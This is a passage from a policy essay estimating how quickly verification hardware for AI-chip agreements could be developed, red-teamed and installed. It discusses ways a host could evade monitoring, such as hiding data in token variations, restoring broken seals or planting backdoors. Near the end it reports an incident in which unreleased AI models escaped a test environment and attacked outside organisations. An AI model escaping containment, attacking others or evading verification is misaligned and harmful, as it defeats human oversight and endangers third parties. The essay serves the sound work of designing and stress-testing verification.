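The history supports this explanation fairly well. Sandia built its seismic station quickly while the test-ban talks were active, and progress slowed after they stalled. Work also moved fast once there was a treaty to enforce. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, and by March 1989 Sandia could report that Americans had installed an inspection portal at a Soviet missile factory. The laboratory had already been developing the equipment, though, and American inspectors lived at the site, so the portal did not have to resist tampering unattended for months.

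In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Krass judged that political changes elsewhere were far more likely to alter attitudes to verification than progress in verification was to change politics. The Trilateral Initiative fits this pattern, since it produced workable equipment and a largely finished legal framework that the governments didn't use.

The budgets were also small by the standards of a crash program. Oleson puts the test-ban organization's 2015 budget at about $126 million. Operation Warp Speed committed roughly a hundred times as much in under eight months. Marleau's first test relied on a State Department verification fund, and he still hoped to arrange another test at a weapons plant.

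Lack of money is a weaker explanation for some of the delays. Anderson writes that the American weapons laboratories had "almost unlimited budgets" for making nuclear weapons and materials safe. They used these budgets to develop much of the world's tamper-resistance technology. Not all of that money was available for treaty work, but the same laboratories had the expertise. The test-ban network also kept growing while the treaty was not in force. According to the Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, supporters of the treaty had warned that nobody would build the network without ratification, yet 314 facilities were complete or under construction.

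Some of the hardest steps depended on someone noticing a problem. A researcher discovered the hidden channel in digital signatures by looking at a proposed scheme and seeing what a dishonest user could do with it. More researchers might have found it sooner, but no manager could have scheduled the discovery. Money alone also could not have made the governments agree on which threats the test-ban network should resist.

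The funding explanation therefore accounts well for slow construction and unused equipment, but less well for the time it took to understand what an opponent could do. None of these programs combined generous funding, urgent political demand and a long hostile test of the finished device, so they don't show how much faster such a test would go with more money. They do show that Sandia's 18 months is a bad estimate of the time it would take, because there is no public evidence that those 18 months included one.

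Demand for AI verification may also be weak at first. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons from nuclear treaties for AI, argued that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI because AI security was a relatively low priority, though this might change as the risks became more pressing. If it changed suddenly, governments would want equipment that few people had been paid to develop. Marleau wanted warhead tools ready before negotiations began because "at that point, there is little time for research and development". He also thought governments might be more willing to negotiate if they already had working equipment, which is nearly the opposite of Krass's view. Both could be partly right, since Sandia's early work on unattended stations did not bring about a test ban but did give negotiators in the late 1970s a station to discuss.

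## AI-chip verification: which parts of a crash schedule can be shortened

In late 2026, negotiators would have had no finished AI verification device to discuss, although more people were asking for one. On July 28, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their own successors. IFP assessed the letter's claims and reported that "barely 50 people" in the world work on technical verification, and that even this count is optimistic. The red team in the earlier example, which matched its host hour for hour, alone needed 600 people for a year.

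Two small companies have begun testing equipment on real AI chips. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and a method called DiFR checks a model's outputs by regenerating them, allowing for the small differences that occur between honest runs. Lucid Computing, a startup, has installed verification equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

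Lucid's testbed is the closest thing in AI verification to a public hostile test, which the seismic stations apparently never had. But the description of it comes from the companies involved and reports no findings. The work is also small. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid has fifteen people and closed a $13 million funding round on November 4. Operation Warp Speed committed about a thousand times as much in 2020.

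IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a verification consortium jointly with industry. The consortium would fund research, provide hardware for testing and coordinate the construction of a data center whose work outsiders could verify. It would also run an "adversarial grand challenge". Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than a megawatt, and would sign mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run existing models but not train new ones. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

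The challenge would pay people to cheat, which no published test of treaty equipment seems to have done. IFP accepts that a mock competition can't match what a leading state would do against a real treaty. It also expects live attacks to miss some weaknesses, such as an employee who could be blackmailed or a hardware backdoor, so it would have experts look for those on paper.

Diplomacy has given engineers little to build toward. The United States and China discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents in September, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month the two presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's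 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). On November 24 a group that included American and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries might develop verification methods that both trust. It describes the methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

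### What money can and cannot speed up

A crash program would have to design a device, build a prototype, have a red team attack it, fix the flaws the attack exposes, manufacture and install the device, and persuade both governments to accept it. Money would speed up every step, but some much more than others.

Design benefits from parallel teams, since a government can pay for several approaches and drop the weak ones. But the field has only about 50 people, so experienced designers are scarce. Prizes could attract more. IFP cites the ZPrize competitions, which paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speed gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. Judges can compare speed by timing two programs, but they can't measure security that directly, so a security prize has to reward people for breaking what others have built.

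Prototyping is probably the easiest step to speed up with money. IFP calls access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck. One AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototyping tens of millions. A crash program could easily afford these sums, which are large for a startup. The red team needs the same hardware and will destroy some of it in testing.

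More testers can complete the same hours of testing sooner, and separate teams can attack different parts of the device at once. The limit is again the number of skilled testers. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies attack the verifiable data center, which would quickly supply very good testers if the agencies reported what they found. Even with more money, the program still wouldn't know when it had tested enough.

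Repairs are hard to schedule because how long they take depends on the flaw. If the red team reports each flaw as it finds it, engineers can start work immediately, and different people can fix unrelated flaws at the same time. A mistake in the basic design takes longer to fix, and adding engineers helps less because each must first understand how a change in one part affects the rest.

Manufacturing can start before testing ends, as it did for the vaccines, if the government is willing to throw away the devices that fail. This works well for enclosures, cables and circuit boards, but less well for chips. A second production line doubles the number of chips but does not make the first one arrive sooner, because each wafer has to go through hundreds of processing steps in order.

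Installation time depends mostly on labor. The data center in the earlier example has 12,500 servers. If a crew took four hours to fit each server, 50 crews working eight-hour days would need 125 days, and 200 crews would need about a month. The host might insist on escorting every crew, in which case the number of escorts could limit how many crews work at once.

Extra money would shorten acceptance the least, because each government has to satisfy itself that the other hasn't hidden anything in the device. IFP recognizes that American leadership could make foreign governments trust the technology less, but thinks the work is so urgent that starting quickly is probably more important than international support. That makes sense for early prototypes, but for the final design, starting without that support may only move the delay to the end of the program. If Chinese engineers first saw the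 device when it was finished, they would want to run their own hostile tests, and the Americans would also have to test every change they asked for. Joint design would start more slowly, but each side could do much of its checking along the way.

### An illustrative calendar

Suppose the device goes through three rounds, and in each the red team attacks it for four months before the engineers rebuild it. In line with the informal estimates from 2026, suppose that a rebuild takes 1.5 months for firmware, 4 for a circuit board and 24 for a new generation of chip, including the repair itself. The earlier formula for repeated rounds then gives these totals, not counting the original design:

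| What engineers rebuild | Time per rebuild | Three full rounds | With attacks twice as fast | If the third attack finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 1.5 months | 16.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| Circuit board | 4 months | 24 months | 18 months | 20 months |
| New chip generation | 24 months | 84 months | 78 months | 60 months |

The four months are an assumption for the arithmetic, and nobody knows whether three rounds would be enough. Three full rounds also end with a repair that nobody has attacked. The last column assumes a better outcome, in which the red team finds no serious flaw in the third round, so the engineers have nothing to rebuild.

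Doubling the speed of the attacks saves six months in every row, which is 36 percent of the firmware schedule but only 7 percent of the schedule for a new chip generation. A government would therefore get much more for its money by hiring testers for a device that engineers can change quickly.

Seven years is too pessimistic an estimate for fixing many flaws in silicon. Revising a finished chip is quicker than developing a new generation, because engineers keep most of the design and change only the faulty part. If a revision took eight months, three rounds would take 36 months instead of 84. A revision can't fix some deeper design flaws, however, and the flawed chips already in data centers would stay there until someone replaced them.

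A real program would probably find different kinds of flaws in different rounds. If it rebuilt firmware, then a board, then firmware again, it would take 5.5 + 8 + 5.5 = 19 months. If the middle flaw instead required a new chip generation, that round alone would take 28 months, longer than the other two combined, and the total would be 39 months.

Designers can reduce this risk by keeping as much of the device as possible changeable after manufacture. For example, they could use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it is made. A flaw in the circuit design might then take weeks to fix instead of years. But the host could try to reconfigure the circuits too. Both governments would also have to approve each change, and their reviews could easily take longer than the engineering.

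### Using inspectors instead of stronger devices

Requiring less of the device can also shorten the schedule. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an international slowdown is already technically possible and lacks only political will. In its proposal, inspectors would work alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, examine equipment by hand and question employees. They could also direct AI agents to search company records for possible violations.

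Ansari's survey of 20 ways to govern AI hardware gives this some support. It lists six verification methods and rates only physical inspection as ready to use now. Baker and colleagues likewise think methods that depend on people could be available soonest. Recruiting and training inspectors takes time, but a government can do it in parallel, without waiting for a chip factory.

The main drawback is that each side would have to let a rival's inspectors into the buildings where it keeps some of its most valuable secrets, every day for as long as the agreement lasted. AI Frontiers also overstates what inspectors could notice when it compares hiding a training run to getting a plane off a runway unseen by air-traffic control. Unlike a moving plane, which looks different from a parked one, a server training a forbidden model can look exactly like one answering customers' questions, so the inspector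 has to rely on records and employees that the host can influence.

AI could let inspectors search sensitive records without reading them. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would examine the host's data, report only whether the host had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The host could prepare documents to mislead the system, and IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and defenses against them. The AI inspector would also need adversarial testing, although engineers could update it faster than they could update a chip.

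Cameras let a small number of inspectors watch more. They can show whether someone has opened a server or brought in new equipment, but not what a chip is computing. A camera in the host's building also needs protection against false pictures, so using cameras still requires a secure device, though an easier one to build.

### Seals that show signs of tampering

If inspectors visit regularly, the device can be tamper-evident instead of tamper-resistant. Ansari argues that a state with an advanced laboratory could alter or probe individual chips, but could not plausibly do this to thousands of them. If each attack leaves a trace, the host's risk of being caught rises with every device it opens.

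Suppose a host opens 1,000 of its 12,500 servers, or 8 percent, and inspectors examine 100 servers at random. If they recognize every broken seal, the chance that they miss all the tampering is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 percent. If they recognize only one broken seal in ten, the chance is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. The red team can therefore concentrate on whether someone can open a server and restore the seal well enough to fool an inspector, which is a narrower question than whether anyone can get in at all.

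Tamper-evident equipment needs frequent inspection, and every report since the last visit is open to doubt. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so monthly visits might interrupt a violation before it was finished, while yearly visits would not. This reasoning also assumes that the host needs to open many devices. If all of them share a secret, opening one could be enough, so every device needs its own key. Seals do little against a backdoor added during manufacturing, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from a state.

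### Several independent layers

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and each country's own intelligence agencies. A host would have to defeat all six to avoid detection.

If each of the six layers had a 50 percent chance of revealing a violation, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98 percent. If the host had secretly defeated all three hardware layers, the other three would still give an 88 percent chance. With a 20 percent chance for each layer, the two figures fall to 74 and 49 percent. Nobody knows the true chances. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblowers and interviews unclear, because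 it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. They also expect hosts to be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Layers of verification devices are expensive, and the host has to accept each device. But they suit a crash program well because separate teams can develop and attack the devices at the same time. Three mediocre devices that fail for different reasons might be ready sooner than one excellent device. Much of this benefit disappears if the devices share a component, such as the trusted computer that analyzes their data.

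### Retrofits and designs without a shared trusted chip

Adding network taps and power sensors to existing data centers avoids the wait for new chips but provides less information. IFP explains that training usually draws more power than running a finished model and produces large, coordinated peaks, but the host might be able to disguise the difference. Power sensors also need separate machines to rerun the host's work, and Baker and colleagues expect the strongest taps to require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

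The network tap in which each side trusts only its own chips now has a published design, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Besides hashing the traffic, the device removes places where the host could hide a message:

- Internet traffic travels in packets, and each packet's header contains some values that the sender can choose freely. The device replaces them with random numbers.
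- Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
- The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the host can't send a code by varying the gaps between them.

Because neither side has to trust the other's processors, the governments can skip the very difficult job of proving that a particular chip contains no backdoor. This would save time at the acceptance step, which extra money speeds up least. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design still needs testing on real equipment, and they recommend that specialists in computer and physical security attack it.

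The worst remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding. A host could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token even when the inspector reruns the outputs. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

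200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the data center runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer. Software that makes each run exactly repeatable could bring the leak close to zero, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has already published some.

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how much better such systems would have to be to let a data center run finished models while preventing most training. It concludes that at least one of three conditions would have to hold: the host could prove what more than 95 percent of its computing or memory was doing; inspectors could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would keep interrupting any secret training; or rerunning the outputs could cut the hidden leak below 0.01 percent of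 its possible size. The writer knew of no prototype that met any of them.

A leak of 0.1 bits is roughly 0.5 percent of the 17 bits a token could carry in Cankaya and colleagues' example. If the essay's percentage refers to the same quantity, the leak would have to shrink about fiftyfold. Smuggling out the one-terabyte model would then take about 136 days instead of two or three. Amodo's pilot, which combines taps with rerunning, could help show whether such a reduction is realistic.

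Another drawback of the tap design is that it moves much of the security problem from the chip to the building. The host might send data out by radio, through the power lines or even by varying the heat the building gives off, so someone has to check that the tapped cables are the only way out. Secret training could also still happen inside the data center, because the tap only makes the results hard to remove. That is a good defense against smuggling out a whole model, but a host that used the secret model for research might need to send out only a short answer.

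### Short agreements and scheduled replacement

Governments could avoid needing a device that lasts a decade by agreeing to limit AI development for a year at a time and replacing the equipment at each renewal. The host would then have less time to study each version, and replacing the device might remove a flaw that the host was saving to exploit later.

But the replacements would have to be ready on time. Suppose each version took a year to design and two more years for three rounds of attack and new circuit boards. To introduce one every year, the program would need three versions in development at once. Money can buy this, because the three teams can work in parallel. Each new version would also need new approval and installation, and either government could withdraw at each renewal.

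Each new version would have to differ enough from the last that the host could not carry over what it had learned, but not so much that the red team had to start again with an unfamiliar device. A reasonable compromise might be to keep a small, well-tested core and change the keys, enclosure and sensors around it.

### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

AI systems that find security flaws would speed up both red teams and hosts. IFP estimates that AI's abilities in cyber operations double roughly every five months. It also describes an incident in July 2026, when several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape from a restricted test environment. They found and shared flaws in software they could reach, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that AI can find and use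 flaws in real software, but it is weaker evidence about sealed hardware, because code alone can't open an enclosure.

If AI made both sides equally faster at the same moment, neither would gain, for the same reason that publishing a design helps both equally. But the red team does most of its work before installation, and the host attacks later with better tools. Suppose the two sides have equal staff, and AI doubles what each person can find in an hour every five months. The red team works for 12 months, and the host then works for 36. Without AI, the host would put in three times as much effort. With AI, the ratio is

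(2^(48/5) − 2^(12/5)) ÷ (2^(12/5) − 1) ≈ 180.

If the governments replaced the device after one year, the ratio would be about 5. These figures are almost certainly too high for hardware, because they depend on the trend lasting four years and applying to every part of the search, including the slow work of cutting open and measuring samples. The direction is probably right, though, so leaving a device unchanged for many years seems risky.

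The inspector's side can respond by continuing to attack its own device after installation, using the same new tools as the host, which gives it a fair chance of finding a flaw first. This helps only if it can fix the flaw quickly, which again favors firmware and other parts that engineers can change.

Designers have a different advantage, because they can use AI before the device is made. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and colleagues tested this on one module of an AI chip design that Nvidia has published. The module receives commands and passes them to other parts of the chip. An automated AI workflow identified what needed protection, suggested possible attacks, and wrote tests to run in a simulation. The module accepted all 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission, and the simulation showed 30 of them reaching other parts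 of the chip.

The result does not prove that a finished chip would be vulnerable, because other circuits might block unauthorized commands before they reached the module. Hasan and colleagues also stress that engineers must check the AI's conclusions with simulation and formal proof. But an engineer who finds a missing permission check at this stage can correct the design file, while finding it after manufacture could mean waiting for a new chip. Even a modest improvement in early checking could therefore save more time than much faster red-teaming at the end.

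A host that could read the published design could search it for flaws just as early and keep quiet about what it found. Designers benefit more if their search removes whole types of flaw, since the host needs only one remaining flaw. AI would be most useful to them on a small device, where engineers could check every result. On a full AI chip, it might produce more warnings than they could investigate.

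AI could also attack the device from inside the data center. IFP warns that some verification equipment could create new openings for attackers, and it lists the AI models running on the monitored chips as possible attackers. A red team would therefore have to test what a capable model could do to the device, even without instructions from the host's staff.

How much each country gains depends partly on whose AI is better. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the leading American ones. If abilities double every five months, that gap is a factor of 2^(8/5), or about three. An American inspector could use this lead to test equipment for a Chinese data center. In an American data center, the host would have the lead, and China would have good reason to reject a device whose security depended on that lead.
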